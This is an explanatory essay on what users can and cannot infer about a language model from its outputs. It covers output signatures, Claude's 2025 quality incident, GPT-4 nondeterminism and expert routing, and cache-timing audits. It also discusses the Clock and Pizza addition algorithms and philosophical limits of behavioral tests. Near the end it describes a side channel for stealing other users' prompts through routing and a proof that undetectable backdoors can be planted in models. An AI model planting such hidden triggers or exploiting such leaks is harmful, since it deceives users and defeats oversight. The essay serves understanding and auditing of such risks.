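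Normalization adds a constraint that is harder to copy. Suppose it gives every hidden state in the toy model a length of 1. The logits of A and B equal the two entries of the hidden state, so they satisfy

*z*ᴬ² + *z*ᴮ² = 1

Logits of 0.6, 0.8, 1.4, 0.4 and 2.2 for A to E satisfy this equation and all the linear relations. Logits of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1.5 also satisfy the linear relations, but 0.5² + 0.5² is only 0.5, so the toy model could not have produced them. Plotted against each other, the logits for A and B lie on a circle, and those for C and D lie on a tilted ellipse. In a real model, the surface is an ellipsoid with thousands of dimensions.

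Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models. To make the test harder, they first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' linear signatures. The model that had produced an output was still the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 from the version saved just before it in training.

Checking an output against a known ellipsoid takes one matrix calculation, but forging an output that passes seems to require finding the ellipsoid first. The general equation for an ellipsoid in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d* + 3)/2 unknowns, and each output supplies one equation. The toy model therefore needs five outputs, while a model with a width of 4,096 needs about 8.4 million. Solving that many equations would take thousands of years for a large model.

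The signature may be forgeable. The difficulty of forging it grows only polynomially with the model's width, well below the standard for cryptography, and someone might find a way to produce outputs that lie on the surface without fitting it first. A forger could also save genuine outputs and splice them into a new sequence. To catch this, a verifier could keep a record of past outputs or use an inverter to check whether each output fits the text before it.

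*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proposes a signature based on the order in which a model ranks tokens. In the toy model, C's logit is always halfway between A's and E's, so the model can't have produced a response that ranks C above both. The paper proves that forging this signature is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The proof covers only forged parameters, and whether someone could forge individual outputs remains an open question for both kinds of signature.

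These methods do little for an ordinary customer. The verifier needs the ellipsoid, which the provider of a closed model would have to share, and an API that returns log-probabilities for at least *d* tokens. According to O'Reilly, Anthropic has never returned log-probabilities. The ellipsoid also depends only on the final normalization and the final matrix, so a provider could compress all the earlier layers and still produce outputs with a valid signature.

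### Claude's quality in August and September 2025

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately degrading the model or had replaced it with a compressed version to save computing power.

Anthropic confirmed that quality had dropped but, in a post-mortem on September 17, blamed three infrastructure bugs and said it never reduced quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system select worse outputs more often than it should have.

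The bugs overlapped and affected different models at different times. One degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with a larger effect in the last week. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), later added Claude Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug. In the worst hour, on August 31, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

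Users correctly noticed a change that Anthropic's own evaluations had missed. Anthropic explained that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that the company's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

A user who had saved a few hundred answers in July could have used an equality test to compare them with answers from August. But if 16% of requests were affected, the MMD would have been about 2.6% of its value with every request affected, and the share was smaller for most of the month. The test would have needed many more samples than usual, or prompts that triggered the bugs.

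Even a clear result would not have revealed the cause. In the "Paris" example, doubling the temperature, which is a sampling setting, has exactly the same effect on the probabilities as halving every entry in the final matrix, which is part of the weights. No number of samples can distinguish the two changes. Compressed weights and faulty sampling code would rarely have identical effects, but a user who sees only that the answers have shifted cannot know which of the many possible causes to test for.

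The claim that the weights stayed the same therefore rests on Anthropic's own account. That account is more persuasive than a bare denial because it gives dates, affected models and examples of the faulty code, and admits failures that outsiders could not have documented. But users had no independent way to check it when similar complaints returned in April 2026. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported those complaints.

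## GPT-4's varying answers and the claim about its routing

At temperature zero, a model should always output its highest-scoring token, so a repeated prompt should get the same answer. In 2023, users found that GPT-4 often gave different ones. That August, the developer Sherman Chann argued in a blog post, *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE*, that the answers varied because GPT-4 was a mixture of experts and other customers' prompts affected which experts processed a user's tokens. If he was right, anyone with API access could detect a model's routing by sending the same prompt a few dozen times.

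### The August 2023 post

Chann sent one prompt to several OpenAI models 30 times at temperature zero and counted the distinct completions. GPT-4 gave 11.7 on average, GPT-3.5-turbo gave 3.7, and two older models gave between 2 and 3.

When someone at a developer roundtable asked OpenAI's staff why GPT-4's answers varied, the staff said they were confused too and suggested a bug or an effect of floating-point arithmetic, according to *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?* by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

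Chann got his idea from *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues. The paper points out that many mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each expert can take. Servers usually process requests from several users together in a batch. If tokens from different requests compete for the same places, the result for each request depends on the whole batch.

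A common rule for the limit is

capacity = *γkN*/*E*

where *N* is the number of tokens in the batch, *k* is the number of experts each token uses, *E* is the number of experts, and *γ* is a margin that the engineers choose. With eight tokens, four experts, one expert per token and a margin of 1, each expert can take two tokens.

Suppose expert 3 can process two tokens per batch and keeps those with the highest scores. A user's token has a score of 0.6 for expert 3, and only one other token in the batch is routed there, so the expert processes both. The user then sends exactly the same prompt again, but in the new batch two tokens from other users have scores of 0.7 and 0.8 for expert 3. The user's token now skips the expert, so the later layers receive a different hidden state, which can change the answer.

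### What the explanation assumed

The evidence that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts came from leaks. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said in June 2023 that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch software library, supported his claim. In July, Patel and Wong (2023) published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a paid report whose details soon leaked. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) says the report described 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two in use at a time.

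Both accounts give a total of roughly 1.8 trillion parameters, but they differ on the number of experts. OpenAI had confirmed neither account when Chann wrote.

Even if the leaks were right, Chann's claim depended on further assumptions. OpenAI's servers had to enforce a capacity limit while answering users, and the limit had to apply to groups containing several users' tokens. The resulting competition between tokens also had to cause more variation than everything else on the servers. His repeat counts did not test any of these assumptions directly.

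Chann was more cautious in the post than in its title. He acknowledged that his test showed only that something made GPT-4 much more variable than the other models, and that he might be wrong about the mixture of experts. The cause could be GPT-4's size instead. He also had no good explanation for the smaller differences among the other models.

He nevertheless speculated that GPT-3.5-turbo was also a mixture of experts, which would undermine the estimate of 7 billion parameters based on its width. But GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 3.7 distinct completions, barely more than the older models. Finlayson and colleagues also later got a few recurring distributions from it, which look more like the result of a few hardware or software setups than of competition with a constantly changing mix of other users' tokens.

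A user soon offered the explanation on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Why the API output is inconsistent*, as one of two leading theories, citing the DeepMind paper. The other was that GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order.

### Why batch size changes a sum

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an extreme example. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first sum is rounded to 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

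A smaller example shows how batch size can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If one processor core adds them from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The next two additions round the same way, so the total is 1,000. If two cores split the work, one adds 1,000 and 4 and gets 1,000 after rounding, while the other adds 4 and 4 and gets 8. Their sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

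A large batch has enough sums for every core to work on its own. A small batch would otherwise leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores. In the example, a request would get 1,000 on a busy server and 1,010 on a quiet one.

The result for a given request changes with the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, and users can't see or control that. Many people had blamed a different effect of parallel hardware, thinking that cores finish in an unpredictable order and so numbers are added in a varying order. Thinking Machines found that this plays no part when a language model is running normally. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

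These differences are usually far too small to matter, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. The rest of the answer can then change completely, because each later token depends on the text before it. In the forum thread, a user found two tokens to which OpenAI's davinci-002 gave the same log-probability, −2.4173014.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives more evidence for this explanation. It compares temperature-zero answers across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and finds that rounding can reverse the order of the top two tokens. Using 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds less, makes the answers much more consistent.

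### Eighty answers from Qwen, then one

Thinking Machines tested its explanation on Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the mixture-of-experts models in this family have 128 experts and use eight for each token. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time.

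The 1,000 completions included 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed where the model gives Feynman's place of birth: 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The researchers then replaced the model's basic operations with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. The batch-invariant versions are slower, however. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the fastest batch-invariant version.

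The new operations left the experts and the router in place, so a mixture of experts can give identical answers every time. Before the change, batch-dependent rounding made the same model give many different answers. Varying answers therefore don't show that users' tokens are competing for experts.

The amount of variation in GPT-4's answers isn't evidence of competition either. Qwen produced 80 distinct completions in 1,000 runs, and the most common appeared only 78 times. A random set of 30 of those runs would contain at least 13 distinct completions on average, more than the 11.7 Chann found for GPT-4. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts were different, and long answers have more chances to diverge. But rounding alone can clearly produce this much variation.

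The Qwen experiment doesn't rule out Chann's mechanism in GPT-4. Fixing the arithmetic made all 1,000 of Qwen's answers identical, so competition for experts was almost certainly not changing them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about servers where such competition does occur, as it may have on OpenAI's in 2023. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes capacity limits for models in use, to stop overloaded experts from delaying the others. So the mechanism is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it affected GPT-4, or by how much. OpenAI could find out by checking its servers' software, or by running GPT-4 with batch-invariant operations and seeing whether the variation disappeared.

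OpenAI's public explanation is too vague to help settle the claim about routing. In November 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" that identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings behind a response. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) attributes any remaining differences to "the inherent non-determinism of our models". In its demonstration, GPT-3.5-turbo answered the same request five times at temperature zero, with the same seed and fingerprint, and four of the five answers differed from one another.

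### Whether mixtures of experts vary more

A weaker version of Chann's inference is more credible. Even without capacity limits, a router can turn a tiny rounding difference into a large one by sending a token to a different expert, which can't happen in a dense model. Suppose a model uses the two highest-scoring experts for each token, and the scores for the second and third are 0.30001 and 0.30000. A rounding difference of 0.00002 can swap them, so that the third expert processes the token instead of the second.

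Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured this by running the same text through two programs, one designed for generating text and the other for training. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, the programs chose different experts in about 10% of routing decisions, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the programs' token probabilities, a measure of how much they differ, was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. When the researchers made the training program reuse the text-generating program's expert choices, the divergence for the mixture of experts fell to 0.00075.

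Routing therefore accounted for most of the extra disagreement between the two programs. The programs differ in more ways than two batches on one server do, so the figures do not measure how much a commercial model's answers would vary.

Tests that changed only the batch found a less consistent difference between dense and mixture-of-experts models. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt at temperature zero under five batch conditions, including alone and with 127 other requests. In the first round, a dense model gave two distinct completions and a mixture-of-experts model gave four, but this difference disappeared when he repeated the test five times.

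| Model | Design | Distinct completions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | 3.8 on average |

A user who saw two distinct completions could not tell from the count whether they came from the dense Qwen3-14B or the mixture of experts. The models also differ in size and family, and Verma did not record which experts they used, so routing may not explain even the higher figure for gpt-oss-20b.

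A dense model's answers can also vary a great deal, for other reasons. Verma found that switching between two programs for computing attention changed the text of 39% to 55% of answers to math problems, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B, repeating the test with the same program changed fewer than 1% of answers. Turning on prefix caching, which reuses earlier work when prompts start the same way, changed about half of Qwen3-8B's answers. A provider that runs different software on different servers, or uses prefix caching for only some requests, could therefore get widely varying answers from a dense model.

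GPT-4's greater variability is therefore weak evidence that it was a mixture of experts. The size of the changes in log-probabilities might be better evidence than the number of distinct answers. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the logits that two programs produced from the same weights. In a dense model, all the differences were close to zero, as expected from 16-bit rounding. In a mixture of experts, most were also close to zero, but a minority were much larger. These large differences became more common as the programs chose different experts in more layers.

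Someone with repeated log-probabilities from an API could look for the same pattern. Before drawing any conclusion, they would have to calibrate the test on many open models of both designs, running on realistic servers. Even then, they could infer at most that the model has a router.

### Different experts, same probabilities

In October 2026, Jin, Wang and colleagues argued in *Router Drift Control* that token probabilities don't identify routing. They consider two routes through a layer that share all but one expert. If the two experts that differ produce the same output for the current token, and the router gives them the same weight, the layer's output is the same on both routes. If the rest of the computation is also the same, so are the logits and probabilities.

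For example, suppose a token uses expert A with either B or C. Expert B doubles the hidden state it receives, and expert C adds (1, 2) to it. If the token's hidden state is (1, 2), both return (2, 4), so no one could tell from the output for this token whether B or C had processed it.

With a hidden state of (3, 1), B would return (6, 2) and C would return (4, 3). Another prompt could therefore show that the experts differ, but not which one had processed the first token. Jin and colleagues care about the difference because training on a token directly updates only the experts that process it.

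The example shows that different routes can produce identical probabilities. However, two experts in a real model will rarely give exactly the same output, and the example does not indicate how often different routes lead to nearly the same probabilities.

Outputs reveal even less about how the experts are numbered. Swapping experts 3 and 17, along with the parts of the router that score them, leaves the model's function unchanged for every prompt. Outputs can therefore never show that "expert 17" processed a token, though they could conceivably help to group tokens that used the same expert.

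In principle, a model's outputs may not reveal whether it has a router. If all the experts in a layer had the same weights, and the router's weights for the chosen experts added up to one, the layer would compute the same function as a single feed-forward step. Trained experts differ, so the output of an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer can jump when a small change in the hidden state makes the router choose different experts, while the output of a standard dense layer changes gradually. Finding such jumps would take tiny adjustments to the hidden state, which an API user can't make.

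### When other people's tokens matter

Routing can have a detectable effect on outputs when requests share experts and an observer controls what else is in the batch. If expert capacity is limited, one person's tokens can displace another's from an expert, so the second person's output contains some information about the first person's input. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes this as a side channel that an attacker can exploit in models where each expert selects a fixed number of tokens from the whole batch.

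A researcher running a model on their own server could look for the same effect by sending one prompt repeatedly while changing the other prompts processed with it. They would have to keep the number and length of the other prompts the same, because changing either can affect the rounding. If the answer still changed, the content of the other prompts would be affecting it, as expected if the prompts share experts.

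That still wouldn't establish that a capacity limit was preventing some tokens from reaching their experts. Even without a limit, the other prompts affect how many tokens each expert processes at once, which can change the rounding. Chann could not have run this test anyway, because OpenAI decided which other customers' requests shared a batch with his.

Strangers' prompts can also affect routing when no expert has reached its capacity limit. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) proposes speeding up models by first giving each token a small set of its highest-scoring experts, then letting it also use experts that the server is already running for other tokens in the batch. With this method, the same token could use different experts depending on what other people had sent.

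### Inferring a model's design from its response times

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, made a much better-supported inference from how a provider runs its models. They concluded that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not disclosed. An embedding model turns a text into a vector that represents it, for uses such as search. It can be a decoder, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, or a bidirectional encoder, in which every token attends to the whole text.

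The researchers used response times to detect caching. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then another that began with the same 4,750 letters but ended differently, and timed the second response. For comparison, they timed responses to new random prompts. They collected 250 response times of each type, in random order, and tested whether responses were faster when the prompt repeated an earlier beginning. They counted a difference as significant only if one that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and they used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests on the same API.

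The OpenAI embedding model responded significantly faster to prompts that began with text it had already received, although the researchers had to send the first prompt 25 times to detect this. They suggest that OpenAI was using several servers with separate caches, so if the first prompt was sent only once, the next would often go to a server that hadn't cached it.

The texts "a b c d" and "a b c x" show why this reveals the design. In a decoder, the tokens "a", "b" and "c" can't attend to what comes after them. Intermediate results at those three positions are the same for both texts, so a server can store them and compute only the last position. In a bidirectional encoder, the first three tokens also attend to "d" or "x". After the first attention step, their hidden states depend on the ending, so the server has to recompute them when the ending changes.

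Another possible explanation was that OpenAI returned a stored vector whenever two texts were similar enough. Gu and colleagues checked this by changing the end of the text, and the returned vector changed too. The server was therefore processing the new ending while somehow saving time on the beginning.

Their conclusion also depends on the model being a transformer. A recurrent network, which reads a text in order and carries a running state forward, could produce the same pattern by saving its state after the shared beginning. The timing data can't confirm that the model is a transformer, though that is a very reasonable assumption for an OpenAI model released in 2024.

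The result is more convincing than Chann's because the researchers controlled the relevant condition, which was whether the server had recently processed the beginning of the text. They found an effect that a bidirectional encoder should not produce if the server computes its outputs exactly. Chann could not turn competition for experts on or off, and the variation he observed also occurs in dense models.

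Outside evidence also gave the timing method some support. The method indicated that GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku shared cached prompts within an organization but not between organizations, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation stated. OpenAI fixed the embedding model's sharing of cached prompts between organizations after the researchers reported it.

However, if the researchers had found no speedup for OpenAI's embedding model, it could still have been a decoder. DeepSeek's API reported that it was reusing cached tokens, but they found no significant difference in its response times.

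## Networks that give the same answers by different means

Knowing that a model is a decoder doesn't explain how it works out a particular answer. Two networks with the same design can learn different algorithms, and if both always answer correctly, their answers don't reveal which algorithm each one uses. Researchers have studied this problem in tiny networks that only do addition, which is far simpler than studying arithmetic in a model such as Claude. They can record every number inside these networks and compare those numbers with the outputs an outsider would see.

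### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 59, where numbers start again at 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 = 11. Each network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives a logit to each of the 59 possible answers, *c*. There are only 3,481 possible input pairs.

Many of the trained networks represented the numbers as points on a circle. The number *a* is at (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and *k* is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle. When *k* = 1, the numbers appear in their usual order.

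One way to add on a circle is to add angles. On an ordinary clock face each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Earlier researchers had found a network that worked like this, and Zhong and colleagues call the method the Clock. It requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which an attention step can do. The logit for each answer is

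*Q*(Clock) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. On the clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 is at 60 degrees, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 is opposite it, at 240 degrees. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the same line through the center. Every other sum has its own line, so the lines cut the disc into slices, and the network works out the sum from the slice that contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values but no multiplication, which suits an ordinary feed-forward step.

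The weakness of the Pizza is that the midpoint moves toward the center as the two numbers get farther apart on the circle. The numbers 5 and 11 are exactly opposite each other on a clock face, as are 4 and 10. Both midpoints are at the center, where all the lines meet, so the network can't tell that the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 2. The logits contain an extra factor that reflects this:

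*Q*(Pizza) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Since 59 is odd, no two numbers on the circle are exactly opposite, but numbers that differ by 29 are nearly opposite. The table gives the logit of the correct answer for four questions, using one circle with *k* = 1.

| Question | Answer | *a* − *b* | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 + 45 | 31 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 + 40 | 31 | 10 | 1 | 0.86 |
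| 55 + 35 | 31 | 20 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 30 + 1 | 31 | 29 | 1 | 0.03 |

The extra factor is the same for all 59 possible answers, so it shrinks the logits without changing their order. At temperature zero, both algorithms always output 31.

A user who could see the logits would only have to check whether the correct answer's logit changes with *a* − *b*. Log-probabilities would also be enough, although they give only the differences between logits. For 30 + 1, the gap between the highest and lowest logits is about 2 for the Clock and 0.05 for the Pizza.

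### When there are more than two candidates

Zhong and colleagues studied two networks in detail, Model A, with fixed attention that gives every token the same weight, and Model B, with standard attention. To measure how much the correct answer's logit depended on *a* − *b*, they took the logit's standard deviation among questions with the same *a* − *b*, averaged the results over all values of *a* − *b*, and divided by the standard deviation among all questions. A score near 0 means that *a* − *b* accounts for nearly all the variation. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. Scores below 0.4 are typical of the Pizza, and higher scores are typical of the Clock.

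Anyone with the full logits could calculate this score, but the strongest evidence required access to the weights. When the researchers removed all but one circle from Model A, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. Model A then got only 33% of questions right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

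An outsider would not have seen these errors, because the complete Model A used several circles with different values of *k*. Numbers that are almost opposite on one circle can be much closer on another. Model A's three main circles had *k* = 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 29, the Pizza factors on these circles are about 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. The network got 91% of questions right with these three circles and 100% with three more.

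Logits can distinguish the Clock from the Pizza only if these are the only two possibilities, and in practice there were others. Some networks seemed to use a mixture, with some circles working like the Clock and others like the Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles closely enough to meet the researchers' threshold, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those networks' algorithms for later work. A low score from a network chosen at random would therefore be much weaker evidence for the Pizza.

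The Pizza's logit pattern also doesn't correspond to a single circuit. Zhong and colleagues prove that any formula that treats *a* and *b* alike and only adds multiples of their coordinates contains the factor cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2). They therefore define the Pizza by its output pattern rather than by the circuit that produces it. This makes it safer to infer "Pizza" from logits, but the label is less informative about the network.

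Even with access to the weights, Zhong and colleagues left one step unexplained. The midpoint's angle is half the angle of the sum, so the feed-forward layer has to double it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they confirmed the doubling by listing the layer's outputs for every possible input, which treats the layer as a black box. The 2024 paper examines how the layer doubles the angle and describes the process as a form of numerical integration.

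### One algorithm or two

Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not really different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, it must be 4, 9 or 14. Only 14 meets both conditions.

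This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime, so McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on one circle. Numbers that are close on one circle are scattered on another, so the groups from several circles overlap mainly at the correct answer. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of the same strategy.

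In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, focusing on the first layer of neurons after the attention step. In both networks, the inputs to a group of neurons that shared a circle formed the same flat disc, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. The neurons in the Clock network also responded more strongly when *a* and *b* were close, which was supposed to be characteristic of Pizza networks. When the researchers trained hundreds of new networks, neither of Zhong and colleagues' two measures always separated fixed attention from standard attention. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

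That conclusion may be too strong. In their own statistical comparison, they label the difference between the two designs "very strong" on one measure, which compares how the output responds to changes in each input. They also found that some neurons in the standard-attention networks contained a term that depends on *a* + *b*, which the Clock would produce. The results seem to fit a range of solutions, with fixed attention nearer one end, at least as well as they fit a single algorithm.

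Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also share an algorithm and an architecture. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) adds a grade between these two. The Clock and the Pizza are weakly equivalent, but whether they share an algorithm depends on the level of description. Both find the answer where several groups overlap, but only the Clock multiplies the coordinates. No measurement of the outputs can determine which level of description to use.

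### Machines that no experiment can tell apart

The mathematician Edward Moore worked out some general limits in a 1956 paper, *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. His machines have a finite number of states. Each state has a fixed output, and each input moves the machine to its next state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but can't open the machine.

Suppose one machine has two states and displays whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. A second machine has four states and counts the 1s modulo 4, but it also displays only "even" or "odd". No sequence of inputs can distinguish them, although the second stores more information about the count. Every machine of this kind has a smallest equivalent, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Experiments can at best identify this smallest machine, and the real one may have any number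 of extra states.

Moore proved that, whatever finite experiment someone has run on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results but would differ in a further test. For example, a machine could display "even" and "odd" correctly for 1,000 inputs and display "even" from then on.

A limit on the number of states solves this problem in principle. If two machines have at most *n* states each and behave differently, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. For four states, the maximum is seven inputs, so an experimenter could try every sequence of 1s and 0s up to that length. A language model can be in a different state for every text that fits in its context window, so this guarantee is useless in practice.

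In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that behavior alone does not determine whether a system is intelligent. He imagines a machine that holds a typed conversation lasting up to an hour. People can type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so a very large team of programmers could list all those in which one side's replies are sensible. To answer, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random, and types the next sentence from it. Block writes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could converse as well as a person.

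He also compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and plays each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but the player didn't think of them. An endpoint that secretly forwards requests to another company's model does much the same.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine reveals its lack of intelligence through its linguistic behavior, not its internal process. Two systems with very different internals could still produce the same answers, whoever is right about intelligence.

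A lookup table that stored an answer to every possible prompt would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to believe that no language model is a complete table of this kind, but it depends on the limits of physical storage, not on the model's answers, which would be the same if it were a lookup table.

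A lookup table for addition modulo 59 would need only 3,481 entries, so its size does not rule out that the networks memorized one. The networks also correctly answered questions that the researchers had left out of training, which is better evidence against memorization. An API user who didn't know which questions had been left out could not make this argument.

### Pictures in the head

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about how people store mental images. Some thought the mind held something like a picture, and others thought it held abstract statements about shapes and positions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior could not settle the question, because experiments always test a representation together with the processes that use it. Two different representations can produce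 the same behavior if the processes differ in a way that compensates.

His proof divides thinking into three steps. An encoding step *E* turns what a person sees into an internal representation, a step *T* transforms it, and a decoding step *D* turns it into a response. Now suppose that a function *f* translates every picture into a list of statements without losing any information, so that its inverse *f*⁻¹ can translate the list back. A theory based on statements can use these steps instead:

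*E*\* = *fE*, *T*\* = *fTf*⁻¹, *D*\* = *Df*⁻¹

When the three steps run in order, each *f* cancels with an *f*⁻¹, leaving *DTE*, so every response is the same as in the picture theory. A similar cancellation hides a change to a model's final matrix and hidden states.

Anderson illustrated this with experiments in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, the mind rotates a grid of dots in small steps until the letter is upright. In the rival theory, the mind stores a list of lines and angles and changes the number that records the letter's tilt in equally small steps. Both theories predict that people will take longer when the letter is more tilted, so reaction times do not distinguish them.

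The argument has limits, some of which Anderson acknowledged. To guarantee matching times, the second theory may have to assume that the mind can translate between formats very quickly, and enough knowledge of the brain could rule that out. He also thought simplicity and efficiency might show whether people use one internal format or several, but not what the formats are. Many theories also make different predictions, so a failed prediction can rule out a theory and all its equivalents.

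Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can lead to qualitatively different performance. For example, if one theory discards a detail that another keeps, no inverse function can restore it. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* is closer to Anderson's view. It argues that neither processing times nor verbal reports can help choose between computational models unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state, and that psychologists therefore have to study the brain as well.

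Timing would not help an outsider tell which algorithm an adding network uses. A transformer performs the same operations whichever two numbers it receives, so neither algorithm should take longer when *a* and *b* are far apart. Errors would be more useful, because a one-circle Pizza fails at particular differences between *a* and *b*, but the trained networks had enough circles to avoid those failures. An outsider who relied on simplicity could have chosen the Clock, which was the familiar explanation before Zhong and colleagues published their results, and would have been wrong about Model A.

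### Backdoors that queries cannot find

So far the two systems have given the same answers to every question anyone has tried. Some other models certainly behave differently on some inputs, but no realistic amount of testing will find the differences.

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave as an attacker wants when the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a model for a customer can add a backdoor that the customer can't detect by querying the model. Even with query access to both the original and altered models, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which they differ, except with negligible probability. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the attacker's secret key.

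The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that nobody can forge a signature in a feasible amount of time without the secret key. This assumption is standard in cryptography, and much of the internet's security depends on it, but nobody has proved it. A 128-bit secret has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so someone who had tried a billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about one in 800 billion. The assumption also rules out shortcuts much faster than guessing.

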